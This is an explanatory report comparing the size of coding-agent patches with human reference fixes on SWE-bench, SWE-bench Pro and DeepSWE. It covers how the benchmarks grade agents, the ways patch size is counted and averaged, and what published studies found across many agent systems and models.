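# The size of coding-agent patches compared with human reference fixes

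## Gold patches and the tests that grade an agent's fix

A coding agent is a language model running inside a program, called the harness, that lets the model read files, run commands and edit code in a software project. An agent's patch is the net change it makes to the project when fixing a bug. Human developers have already fixed many bugs in open-source software, so researchers can compare the agent's patch with the human one. The agent's patch is usually larger. Much of the evidence on how much larger it is, and on what the extra lines are for, comes from benchmarks, which are fixed collections of programming tasks with automatic tests that check whether a fix works.

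Programmers write a patch as a diff, which marks each removed line with a minus sign and each added line with a plus sign. A replaced line therefore appears twice, in its old form and its new one. A contiguous block of changed lines is called a hunk. Most of the projects in this literature are hosted on GitHub, where a person proposes a change by opening a pull request, which consists of a diff and an explanation. The project's maintainers read it and either merge or reject it. The bug report or feature request that prompted it is usually in a separate thread, called an issue.

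This is the core of a real diff from Django, a framework for building websites in Python:

```diff
-    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

The issue is that Django accepts usernames ending in a line break. In a Python regular expression, `$` matches at the end of a text and also just before a final line break, while `\Z` matches only at the very end. Django mistakenly used `$` in two places in one file, so the full fix has two hunks, each of which removes one line and adds one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reprints the full fix.

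### From an issue to a verdict

The Django bug is a task in SWE-bench, the model for most later benchmarks. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after the developers' fix and dropped every task in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

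Jimenez and colleagues split each surviving pull request into two patches. Changes to any file whose path contains a word such as "test" or "testing" go into the test patch, and all other changes go into the gold patch, the reference solution. The rule depends only on file paths, so the gold patch also includes any documentation the developers updated along with the code. This split has a large effect on any comparison of sizes, because an agent patch includes whatever tests the agent wrote, while the gold patch excludes the developers' tests. The developers changed test files in every task, since that was a condition for inclusion in the benchmark.

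The agent receives the text of the issue and a snapshot of the project from just before the fix, but not the gold patch or the test patch. In one such setup, described on the research institute Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* benchmark page, the model works in a container without network access, where it can run shell commands and edit files. Epoch AI also deletes the part of the project's version history that came after the issue, so that the model can't look up the human fix there. When the model stops, its changes are graded.

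Grading follows a fixed order in the procedure that Jimenez and colleagues published:

1. The grading program restores the original snapshot and installs the project.
2. It applies the developers' test patch, then the model's patch.
3. It runs the test files that the test patch touches.
4. It compares the results with two lists of tests stored with the task.

The first list, FAIL_TO_PASS, holds the tests that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. For the Django bug, it would include a test that checks that a username with a trailing line break is rejected. The second list, PASS_TO_PASS, holds the tests that passed both before and after the fix, such as one that checks that ordinary usernames are still accepted. The task counts as resolved only if every test on both lists passes, and a missing test counts as a failure. The median task has one test on the first list and 51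 on the second, so most of the tests check behavior that already worked.

Tests written by the agent do not affect its grade. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) note in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* that SWE-bench grading resets the test files, so an agent's changes to them cannot alter the result. New test files that the agent adds elsewhere have no effect either, because the grading program runs only the files named in the test patch.

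Epoch AI tells models in the prompt not to modify the tests, because a model that edits the tests might rename a method everywhere, including in the tests, and then fail when the developers' original tests call the old name. This instruction probably also makes patches smaller. Two studies of the same model on the same tasks can therefore report different patch sizes because their prompts give different instructions about tests.

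### How large gold patches are

The average gold patch in the full SWE-bench dataset adds or removes 32.8 lines across 1.7 files and three functions. Jimenez and colleagues put the median at about 15 lines in a single function, so the average overstates the size of a typical patch. The largest gold patch has 5,888 lines. The average also varies widely by project, with 18.5 lines in Django and 124.8 in xarray, a library for labelled arrays.

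Most comparisons of patch sizes use a smaller and easier set, SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI created it in 2024, after complaints that some of the original tasks had vague descriptions or unfair tests. Experienced developers reviewed 1,699 tasks, three to a task, and 500 tasks passed the review. The reviewers also estimated how long an engineer who knew the project would need for each fix. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, set these estimates beside the gold patches:

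| Estimated time for the fix | Share of the 500 tasks | Average changed lines in the gold patch |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |

Excluding the three tasks in the band above four hours, the tasks in the table average roughly 13 changed lines. The time estimates look optimistic. Brand and Denain cite a small trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, in which engineers needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes for four tasks from the shortest band. Four tasks are too few to be conclusive, and the line counts do not depend on the time estimates. Judging by the bands, more than nine tenths of the benchmark consists of small edits. By the same analysis, 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, 9% are feature requests and the rest are refactorings, which change the structure of code but not its behaviour.

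When the gold patch is small, adding even one test can greatly increase the ratio of the agent's patch size to the gold patch's. If an agent writes exactly the developers' five-line fix and adds a 20-line test, its patch is five times as long as the gold patch, even though the source code is identical.

### Benchmarks with larger tasks

The data company Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro partly because many gold patches in SWE-bench Verified are so small. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) point out in *SWE-Bench Pro* that 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need a change of only one or two lines. They excluded such trivial edits from their own benchmark and required every gold patch to change at least 10 lines. These patches change an average of 107.4 lines, about eight times the rough average for SWE-bench Verified, across an average of 4.1 files.

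SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, including bug fixes, new features, security work, performance improvements and interface changes. The code is in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Scale AI published 731 of the tasks and keeps the rest private, including 276 from the closed code of start-ups. Test patches and gold patches are split as in SWE-bench, but in addition to the problem description, the agent receives a list of requirements written by people and, where the tests depend on them, the names of the functions and classes it has to create.

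Epoch AI describes DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, as 113 original tasks that require long stretches of independent work, spread over 91 open-source projects. According to *MemTrace* (2026), a paper on memory for coding agents, 35 of the tasks are in TypeScript, 34 each in Python and Go, and five each in JavaScript and Rust. The tasks are to implement features, so agents' patches for them are large. Goel and colleagues divided the patches of 18 models into units, which are blocks of changed lines that can be reverted on their own. Their totals come to about 28 units per patch on DeepSWE, compared with 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified.

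DeepSWE's human reference patches are gold patches only in a looser sense. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects concerned, so each patch is a developer's work that no maintainer has reviewed and merged. Hand-written programs grade an agent's fix by checking observable behaviour, so the agent doesn't have to guess the names or structure the reference author chose.

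### The standing of SWE-bench Verified in late 2026

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had created, and advised other developers to do the same.

One was the tests. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests require implementation details that the description never mentions. A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, is typical. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails immediately. Jimenez and colleagues had a filter meant to remove such tasks, but it evidently missed some. In another 18.8%, the tests check behaviour that the description does not specify.

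The 59.4% figure covers only tasks that a strong model kept failing. Bad tests are bound to be more common among those tasks, so the figure is not the error rate of the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, which is still well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated eight months earlier.

The other reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks and their solutions during training. OpenAI used GPT-5 to elicit task details from three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three reproduced material they could only have memorized from training. Given only the task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the Django username fix shown above, including both replaced patterns and the correct line numbers.

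Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still publishes results on 484 of the tasks. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement because its probes there found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model recited a complete gold patch. DeepSWE has since replaced a SWE-bench Pro component in Artificial Analysis's widely watched index of coding agents, according to a Datacurve talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), a conference site.

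Researchers who study patches rather than scores still use SWE-bench Verified because it offers hundreds of human fixes to compare against. However, two of its faults should make the difference in size between the agents' source code and the gold patch look smaller than it would on fresh bugs. First, a model that remembers the gold patch is likely to write a patch of similar size. Second, some tests accept only the developers' approach and reject correct patches that use another, so these patches are missing from studies that look only at resolved tasks, as studies of patch size often do. None of the work discussed here measures how much these faults reduce the difference, and neither fault would stop an agent from adding tests or documentation.

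### Why compare sizes at all

A benchmark counts a task as resolved when the tests pass, regardless of how much a person will have to read before merging the patch. An agent could fix the Django bug by changing four lines or two hundred, and the benchmark would record the same success. In *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026) analysed 14,922 agent runs on five benchmarks and similarly note that a passing result does not establish that maintainers would accept the patch. They advise teams to look at a patch's scope alongside the test results, and the gold patch is the obvious baseline for that scope.

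A gold patch is an imperfect yardstick for size because it is one fix that maintainers accepted, and nobody selected it for being short. Jimenez and colleagues noticed that many gold patches make structural improvements well beyond the issue and prevent problems that no one has reported yet. Sometimes the mismatch comes from how the benchmark divided a project's history into tasks. In one task that OpenAI audited, from the algebra library sympy, the developers' pull request repaired three separate faults in a function, but the task description mentions only the last. An agent that followed the description exactly could write a much smaller patch than the developers did, and it would fail the tests. Goel and colleagues graded human and agent patches by the same method and found that developers' patches also contain code that the task tests do not need. An agent patch can therefore be the same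 size as the gold patch and still change more than the fix requires.

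## How the size of a patch is counted

The Django fix shown earlier changes four lines in two hunks of one file. It changes no functions, since both regular expressions sit in the body of a class, outside any function. Studies of agent patches use all of these counts and a few others:

| Measure | Definition | Django fix |
|---|---|---|
| Total changed lines | Lines added plus lines removed | 4 |
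| Net lines | Lines added minus lines removed | 0 |
| Hunks | Contiguous blocks of changed lines | 2 |
| Files touched | Distinct files with at least one change | 1 |
| Functions touched | Distinct functions or methods with at least one change | 0 |
| Added cyclomatic complexity | Branching in the changed files after the patch, minus branching before it | 0 |

A task's size ratio is the agent patch's count on one of these measures divided by the gold patch's count. A ratio of 1 means the two patches are the same size on that measure.

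### Lines and hunks

The usual measure of patch size is total changed lines. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare the patches of 28 repair systems with the gold patches of SWE-bench Verified. The count left out context lines, the unchanged lines that a diff prints around each change to show where it belongs. Git, the version-control program GitHub is built on, prints three context lines on each side of a change by default, so the Django diff shows 16 lines of code, of which four are changed.

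Other studies may have included context lines and headers in patch size. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) reports that gold patches average 19.5 lines on the easiest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, those in the under-15-minutes band. Brand and Denain put the average for the same band at 5. Adding six context lines per hunk and Git's header lines to the 5 gives about 19, so Ceka and colleagues probably counted the whole text of the diff. For small patches, that would pull the ratio of agent to gold patch size towards 1. If the gold patch changes four lines in one hunk and the agent changes eight, the ratio is 2.0 on changed lines, but only about 1.3 when both diffs include the same 11 lines of context and headers.

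A line count also gives a closing bracket the same weight as a rewritten condition, so Ceka and colleagues also measured the edit distance between the two patches, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. But this measures how much the patches differ, and they acknowledge that it can be large when the agent has found another valid fix. Studies of single functions count a similar distance in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes.

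Net lines measure how much the project grows. A patch that deletes 100 lines and writes 100 new ones has a net size of zero, although a reviewer has 200 lines to read. Net size also makes a poor denominator. The Django fix has a net size of zero, so no ratio can be computed for it. If a gold patch shortens the code, any agent patch that lengthens it gets a negative ratio. Shayanfar and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing added lines by all changed lines. That gives 0.5 for the Django fix, but it measures the share of changed lines that are additions, not how many lines changed.

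The number of hunks is a rough guide to how many separate places a patch changes. A new 300-line file counts as one hunk, and so does a one-character correction. The boundaries between hunks also depend partly on convention. Goel and colleagues merge two blocks of changes if at most one unchanged line separates them, while Git's default setting merges them across up to six. Two edits four lines apart are therefore two blocks for Goel and colleagues but one hunk in a standard Git diff. Ceka and colleagues use a software library to read hunks from diffs.

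### Files, functions and branching

The number of files touched shows how widely a patch spreads, but a forgotten script counts as much as a file at the core of the project. It also doesn't show how the changes are distributed. Shayanfar and colleagues give the example of two patches that each change 100 lines in two files, one split 90 to 10 and the other 50 to 50. They separate such cases with normalised entropy, where p is the share of the changed lines in each file and n is the number of files:

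```text
entropy = -(sum over files of p × log2 p) / log2 n
```

The first patch has an entropy of 0.47 and the second has an entropy of 1. A patch that edits ten files equally would also score 1, so entropy is only useful alongside the file count. Shayanfar and colleagues set entropy to zero for single-file patches.

Counting the functions a patch changes is more precise than counting files, at least when the change is inside a function. Edits to constants, imports and class attributes fall outside functions, so they aren't counted. For a fix like Django's, the human reference patch therefore has a count of zero, and the ratio of the agent's count to it is undefined.

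Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a piece of code. A function without branches has a complexity of 1, and each `if` or loop adds one. Luo and colleagues compute it for the changed files before and after the patch and take the difference. This captures extra conditions and special cases, which a line count doesn't distinguish from other code. It doesn't capture needless edits without branches, even long ones.

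In *Evaluating Software Development Agents*, Chen and Jiang (2024) instead divided complexity by the number of lines of code, which can reverse the result. One of their ten agents was SWE-agent, an open-source harness, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the tasks it resolved, complexity per line fell from 0.243 to 0.236, and they suggested that its patches may have simplified the code. Luo and colleagues studied what appears to be the same set of patches, from the same harness and model on the same 168 resolved tasks, and by their measure the patches added 136% more complexity than the gold patches. Both findings can hold if the agent added a lot of code with few branches, which would raise total complexity while lowering the average per line. This explanation is more likely than simplification, because Chen and Jiang also found that the agent's patches left 640 extra files in the projects.

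### Overlap with the gold patch

An agent patch can equal the gold patch on every measure of size and still change different code. To check for this, Chen and Jiang compared which files and functions the two patches modify. For files, precision is the share of the agent's files that the gold patch also changes, recall is the share of the gold patch's files that the agent also changes, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. F1 equals 1 only when both patches change the same files. If the gold patch changes one file, and the agent changes that file and leaves a script behind, precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67.

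Leftover files lower the overlap even when the agent fixed the right file. SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet touched exactly the gold patch's files in only 15% of its resolved tasks, and the 640 extra files are probably much of the reason the share is so low. Overlap also ignores how much code changed, so an agent that needlessly rewrites the whole of the right function still gets a perfect score. At the function level, a correct two-line fix in a different function scores zero.

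### The log-ratio and a worked example

Shayanfar and colleagues express size ratios on a logarithmic scale, separately for files, changed lines and functions:

```text
log-ratio = log10(agent's count / gold patch's count)
```

The base-10 logarithm of the agent's count divided by the gold count is zero when the two patches are the same size. It is about +0.30 when the agent's patch has twice the gold count and −0.30 when it has half, so doubling and halving are equally far from zero. The raw ratios are 2.0 and 0.5, and averaging them to get 1.25 would make it look as if the agent tends to write more.

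For example, a task's gold patch might change only 4 lines of source code, while the agent's patch changes 5 lines of source code, adds 18 lines of tests and adds 3 lines to the changelog, where the project lists its changes for users.

| Files counted | Agent | Gold | Size ratio | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All files | 26 | 4 | 6.5 | +0.81 |
| All except tests | 8 | 4 | 2.0 | +0.30 |
| Source code only | 5 | 4 | 1.25 | +0.10 |

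The same patch is 6.5 times as large as the developers' fix or 25% larger, depending on which files are counted. The 6.5 ratio is also uneven, because the gold patch leaves out the developers' tests by design. If they had written 15 lines of tests for this fix, counting all files on both sides would give 26 lines against 19, a ratio of about 1.4.

Which files are counted matters just as much in real data. For the typical model in the study by Goel and colleagues, the ratio of agent to human patch size on SWE-bench Verified is 2.33 over all files, 1.09 outside tests and 0.86 on source code. Depending on which ratio they saw, a reader could conclude that agents write much larger fixes than people do or somewhat smaller ones.

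### Sorting the lines

To compute such ratios, a program has to decide what each changed line is, and it mostly goes by file names. Goel and colleagues apply their rules in a fixed order:

1. A file is a test if the developers' test patch contains it, if it is in a folder with a name such as `tests`, or if its own name fits a pattern such as `test_*.py`.
2. Files in a documentation folder, changelogs, and files ending in `.rst`, `.txt` or `.md` are documentation.
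3. JSON, YAML, lock files and similar formats are configuration.
4. A change that leaves the program's structure intact, such as a new comment or different spacing, is formatting.
5. Everything else is source code.

Rules like these misclassify some files. Many Python projects list the packages they depend on in `requirements.txt`, which counts as documentation here because it ends in `.txt`. Django ships its testing tools to users in a folder called `test`, so a change to those tools counts as a test edit even though they are product code. The path rule that Jimenez and colleagues used to build SWE-bench would also count it as a test edit.

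Leftover scripts are the hardest files to classify. Before fixing a bug, an agent often writes a short script that triggers it, and sometimes doesn't delete the script afterwards. Under the rules above, this script counts as a test if it is called `test_bug.py` but as source code if it is called `reproduce.py`. Ceka and colleagues count such files separately. Luo and colleagues checked each patch by hand and report how many contain test or reproduction edits, but their size figures still include those lines.

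Automatically generated files can account for most of the changed lines in a patch. Adding one dependency can change hundreds of lines in a lock file, which records the exact version of every package and which few reviewers read. Running a formatting tool over an old file can inflate the count in a similar way. Git normally detects when a file has been moved and shows only the changes inside it, but with that setting off, moving a 300-line file counts as 600 changed lines, 300 deleted and 300 added.

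Comments and docstrings, the descriptions that Python programmers write inside functions, can also make the agent's patch look small. In FeatureBench, a benchmark where agents restore deleted code, comments and docstrings make up 33.8% of the lines in the gold patches. An agent can pass the tests without restoring them, which Shayanfar and colleagues suggest is one reason accepted patches there are shorter than the gold patches.

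### Combining many tasks into one number

Suppose the agent from the worked example also resolves a second task, where the gold patch changes 40 lines of source code and the agent changes 30. The source-code ratios for the two tasks are 1.25 and 0.75.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the ratios | (1.25 + 0.75) / 2 | 1.0 |
| Ratio of the sums | (5 + 30) / (4 + 40) | 0.80 |
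| Mean log-ratio, converted back | 10 to the power (0.097 − 0.125) / 2 | 0.97 |

The mean of the ratios gives each task equal weight, so one extra line on a four-line fix offsets a saving of ten lines on a forty-line fix. It better reflects how an agent behaves on an average task, but a few extreme values can distort it. The ratio of the sums gives each line equal weight, so large tasks dominate it. This is the figure needed to estimate how much code a team will have to read in total.

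The choice between comparing total patch sizes and averaging the ratios of individual tasks seems to have reversed the result for Gru, a commercial agent. Two studies examined Gru, apparently using the same submission with 226 resolved tasks. Chen and Jiang report an average of 5.67 changed lines for Gru and 7.48 for the gold patches, which gives a ratio of 0.76. Luo and colleagues averaged the ratios of individual tasks and found Gru's patches 34% larger than the gold patches. The studies may differ in other details of counting, but a few tasks with tiny gold patches and long agent patches would be enough to cause the reversal.

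Such outliers have little effect on the median of the task ratios, which is 1.00 for the source code in Goel and colleagues' study. The ratio of sums for the median model is 0.86. So agents write as many lines as the developers on a typical task and save lines mainly on the larger ones.

### Reading percentages and averages

Luo and colleagues report patch size as a percentage above or below the size of the gold patch. An increase of 120% therefore means that the agent patch is 2.2 times as large as the gold patch, not 1.2 times.

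Their headline figure is that the median system makes 121.78% more changes than the developers. They averaged the task ratios within each of the 28 systems, then took the median of the 28 averages. The figure therefore describes a typical system's average, which can be far from the ratio for a typical patch. If an agent matches the gold patch's size on 99 tasks and writes 100 times as much on the hundredth, its average is 1.99, or "+99%". The most extreme submission, from Zai with the model GLM 4.6, averages +15,143%, about 152 times the gold patch, and 320 of its 341 resolved patches contain test or reproduction edits.

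Goel and colleagues describe their ratio of 2.33 as in line with this result, which works out to 2.22. The numbers are close, but they come from different systems, and one appears to be a ratio of sums while the other is a mean of ratios. Both support the broad claim that agent patches are larger when tests are counted, but neither confirms the other's exact value.

Percentages are meaningless for measures that can be negative. Luo and colleagues also track Halstead time, an estimate of programming effort based on the operators and operands in the code, and report a difference of −14,812% for Zai. A ratio that stays positive can't produce a drop of more than 100%, so the average ratio must have been negative. This happens when one patch raises the estimate for a file and the other lowers it.

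### Which tasks to compare

Most studies of patch size include only resolved tasks, since the size of a broken patch is hard to interpret. This skews the sample towards tasks with small fixes. Chen and Jiang found that gold patches average 9.29 changed lines on issues that at least one of their ten agents resolved and 24.12 lines on the rest. Added tests raise the all-files ratio most when the fix is small, so restricting the comparison to resolved tasks can raise that ratio. Including failed attempts introduces a different bias, because some are small only because the agent missed part of the fix. Ceka and colleagues measured patch sizes on all tasks for which every agent had produced a patch, whether or not it worked, but calculated edit distances only for resolved tasks, so the two sets of results describe different patches.

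Two models' ratios can also differ only because they resolved different tasks. Suppose a second model writes the same patch as the first on the four-line task but fails the forty-line one. Its source-code ratio over the tasks it resolved is 1.25, against 0.80 for the first model. Shayanfar and colleagues warn about this in their own results. Larger Claude models matched the gold patch's scope more often, but each model had resolved a different set of tasks, so the trend does not show that a larger model would write a smaller patch for a given task.

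Comparing models only on tasks they all resolved keeps differences between tasks from skewing the results, but it leaves out many tasks. Goel and colleagues' 18 models resolved 482 tasks between them, but only 114 were resolved by all 18, and tasks that even the weakest model can solve are likely to be easy. A statistical model that estimates a separate effect for each task can use the full set and still account for differences between tasks.

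### What a size comparison has to state

- The unit (lines, hunks, files or functions) and, for lines, whether context lines count.
- The kinds of file included on each side, especially tests, documentation, generated files and leftover scripts.
- The method of combining tasks, and whether an average or median runs over patches, tasks or models.
- The tasks included, whether all of them or only resolved ones, and whether each model has its own set or all share one.
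- The harness and any instruction in the prompt about writing tests or keeping the patch small.

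## Agent patches and gold patches on coding benchmarks

In 2024, patches from SWE-agent were slightly larger than the developers' patches. With GPT-4 Turbo, its resolved patches on SWE-bench added an average of 5.7 lines, compared with 3.6 in the gold patches for the same tasks. They also had more hunks (1.5 compared with 1.3) and changed more files (1.2 compared with 1.0). These averages exclude the largest tenth of the values, and including them would have widened the gap. Most of the extra lines were scripts that the agent wrote to reproduce the bug and did not delete. SWE-agent also deleted fewer lines per patch than the developers (1.3 compared with 2.0). Results with Claude 3 Opus were similar.

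### Ten agents from August 2024

Chen and Jiang found a much wider spread among the top ten agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in August 2024. For each agent, they averaged the number of changed lines in its patches and in the gold patches over the tasks it resolved. The table gives these averages for eight of the agents, with the size ratio calculated from them.

| Agent | Changed lines, agent | Changed lines, gold | Size ratio | Net lines, agent | Net lines, gold |
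|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HoneyComb | 47.5 | 7.7 | 6.2 | 34.8 | 2.4 |
| SWE-agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.4 | 7.9 | 5.5 | 27.8 | 1.6 |
| EPAM AI/Run, GPT-4o | 10.9 | 6.5 | 1.7 | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| AppMap Navie, GPT-4o | 8.1 | 6.9 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Factory Code Droid | 7.0 | 7.6 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| AutoCodeRover, GPT-4o | 6.5 | 7.9 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Amazon Q Developer, April 2024 | 6.1 | 7.9 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
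| Gru | 5.7 | 7.5 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

Half of these agents changed fewer lines than the developers on average, although the difference for Factory Code Droid could be due to chance. Only Gru and the April version of Amazon Q Developer matched the developers in net size (lines added minus lines deleted). AutoCodeRover changed fewer lines in total than the developers but made the projects grow more because it deleted less old code. Its averages work out to 4.7 lines added and 1.9 deleted per patch, compared with 5.1 and 2.9 for the developers.

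The two largest ratios have different causes. SWE-agent left hundreds of extra files behind. HoneyComb left no extra code files, so most of its extra lines probably went into files that already existed. It changed exactly the same files as the gold patch in only 55% of the tasks it resolved.

### Fixed workflows and open-ended agents

Much of this spread comes from how much freedom the harness gives the model. Ceka and colleagues compared two kinds of system. Agentless and AutoCodeRover are workflow systems, which take the model through fixed steps such as locating the fault and writing the fix. SWE-agent and OpenHands, another open-source harness, let the model decide which commands to run and which files to create. The averages below cover the 424 tasks for which all four systems produced a patch with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whether or not the patch worked.

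| Source of the patch | Lines in the diff | Files edited | Files added | Hunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers (gold patch) | 38.7 | 1.26 | 0 | 2.51 |
| Agentless | 22.0 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.32 |
| AutoCodeRover | 23.0 | 1.03 | 0 | 1.25 |
| SWE-agent | 101.5 | 2.96 | 1.60 | 3.62 |
| OpenHands | 474.2 | 5.18 | 3.97 | 4.97 |

These line counts probably include context lines, so they aren't comparable with Chen and Jiang's, but the ranking is still clear. With the same model, OpenHands produced diffs more than 20 times as long as Agentless did.

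The workflow systems' patches are sometimes short because they are incomplete. On the easiest tasks, Agentless and the developers wrote diffs of almost equal length, at 19.4 and 19.5 lines. On tasks estimated to take one to four hours, Agentless averaged 33 lines and the developers 116. But no system solved more than 19% of those harder tasks, so most of the short patches for them are failed attempts. When Ceka and colleagues read patches for 50 tasks by hand, they found that Agentless sometimes fixed a bug in one place but missed the other places where it occurred.

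The OpenHands average has the opposite problem, since a few enormous patches can dominate it. Its diffs averaged 857 lines on the easiest tasks but only 260 on the hard ones, so the average seems a poor measure of how much code the fixes took. A file list in the blog post *Do SWE-Agents Solve Multi-File Issues Like Humans?*, which examined leading systems from late 2024, suggests why. One OpenHands patch for Sphinx, a tool that builds documentation websites, contains 31 files, only two of which belong to Sphinx. The rest are a test script and a small trial website, including 25 files that Sphinx generated when the agent built the site. One of those is the full source of jQuery, a JavaScript library of roughly 10,000 lines, which alone would add more than 20 lines to an average over 424 tasks.

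Leftovers account for only part of the difference. In one task from the astronomy library astropy, the developers changed seven lines to restore Python's default attribute lookup. An agent wrote 53 lines of fallback logic and attribute checks for the same bug.

### Twenty-eight leaderboard systems

Luo and colleagues published the broadest comparison in August 2026, covering 28 systems from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as it stood in November 2025. They found median increases over the gold patches of 121.78% in total changes, 80.91% in net changes, 13.06% in edited files and 43.99% in added cyclomatic complexity.

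The table shows the median and a selection of systems. The last column counts the resolved patches that contain edits to tests or reproduction scripts.

| System and model | Total lines | Net lines | Files | Complexity | Patches with test or reproduction edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +18% | −16% | −3% | −23% | 0 of 254 |
| AutoCodeRover, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +21% | −10% | −1% | −4% | 0 of 231 |
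| Trae, several models | +98% | +59% | +3% | +18% | 0 of 376 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | +127% | +114% | +10% | +57% | 6 of 359 |
| Refact, Claude 4 Sonnet | +654% | +572% | +63% | +164% | 200 of 372 |
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | +691% | +1,158% | +38% | +117% | 43 of 333 |
| Median of the 28 systems | +122% | +81% | +13% | +44% | 7 |

All 28 systems make more total changes than the gold patches. Luo and colleagues state the same for the other three measures, but their results contradict this. Three systems make smaller net changes than the gold patches, five edit fewer files, and six add less complexity.

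These totals include test files, but test files account for little of the median. The typical system resolved nearly 290 tasks, and only about seven of its patches contained any test or reproduction edits. Five systems had no such edits, and their patches were still 18% to 98% larger than the gold patches by this method. The extra size of a typical system's patches in this study must therefore come mostly from source code, comments and documentation, which Luo and colleagues don't separate.

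Luo and colleagues attribute the four averages above +1,000% largely to test and reproduction edits, and they describe those four systems as having the most such edits. That description isn't quite right, because Refact has 200 patches with these edits and an average of +654%, while SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the four, has only 136. Systems with more of these edits still clearly tend to have higher averages.

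The complexity result also depends on test and reproduction edits. Among the five systems without any such edits, the difference in added complexity ranges from −26% to +43%, and three of the five add less complexity than the developers. The median of +44% is therefore not evidence that agents generally write fixes with more branches. Chen and Jiang's measure, complexity per line of code, rose significantly for five of their ten agents, but each increase was less than 0.001 from a base of about 0.26.

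These systems are old as of late 2026. Most run on models from 2024 or the first half of 2025, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet, and the newest use GPT-5 and GLM 4.6.

The data also show no steady trend from older models to newer ones. SWE-agent appears with five models, and its total changes exceed the gold patches by 466% with GPT-4o, 1,009% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 276% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 691% with Claude 4 Sonnet. With the fifth, a small model trained specifically for SWE-agent, the excess is 4,462%, and all 201 resolved patches contain test or reproduction edits.

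### Eighteen recent models

The study by Goel and colleagues is the best guide to current models. They ran 18, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, in a single harness, GitHub's Copilot CLI, and separated tests, other text and code. The ratios vary across models, and those for the median model appear earlier in this report.

| Files counted | Lowest model | Median model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
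| All files | 0.94 | 2.33 | 5.10 |
| All except tests | 0.79 | 1.09 | 2.03 |
| Source code only | 0.72 | 0.86 | 1.36 |

Most of the extra lines in agent patches are in test files. Of the 6,728 resolved patches, 81.5% edit a test file, and 60% of the lines that agents changed are in test files. Reducing the overall ratio of 2.33 by 60% gives about 0.93, close to the reported 1.09. The two figures need not match exactly because the 60% pools all models, while 1.09 is for the median model.

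Tests make up a smaller share of the patches by number of edits than by length. The patches contain 30,265 edits that can be reverted separately. About half are code, 38% are tests, and 11% are documentation, comments, formatting and configuration. The typical test edit is considerably longer than the typical code edit because an agent can write a whole new test file in one block, while it often changes only a few lines of source code at a time.

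Fourteen of the 18 models wrote less source code than the developers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest ratio, at 0.72, followed by GPT-5.6 Luna at 0.74. The four exceptions were Claude Haiku 4.5, at 1.15, and three versions of Gemini Flash, at 1.32 to 1.36. A model that adds many tests doesn't necessarily write long fixes. GPT-6.1 Sol appears to add more tests than any other model in the study, but its source-code ratio was 0.84.

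One model changed slightly fewer lines than the developers (a ratio of 0.94), even counting its tests. The model is probably Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose patches contain few test edits.

The gold patch leaves out the developers' tests, so the overall figure of 2.33 compares a fix plus tests with a fix alone. None of the studies discussed here adds the developers' test patches back, so none measures whether agents write more test code than the developers did for the same bugs.

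### Two different reasons for "twice as large"

Luo and colleagues' figure of 2.22 and Goel and colleagues' figure of 2.33 differ in where the extra lines come from, as well as in how they were averaged. The extra lines are mostly tests in the recent patches, but they can't be in the leaderboard patches, because so few of those contain test edits.

The method of averaging probably accounts for much of the leaderboard figure. Gru has already shown how large that effect can be. SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also seems to appear in both Chen and Jiang's study and Luo and colleagues', gives a second case:

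| Submission | Ratio of average sizes (Chen and Jiang) | Average of task ratios (Luo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Gru | 0.76 | 1.34 |
| SWE-agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.5 | 11.1 |

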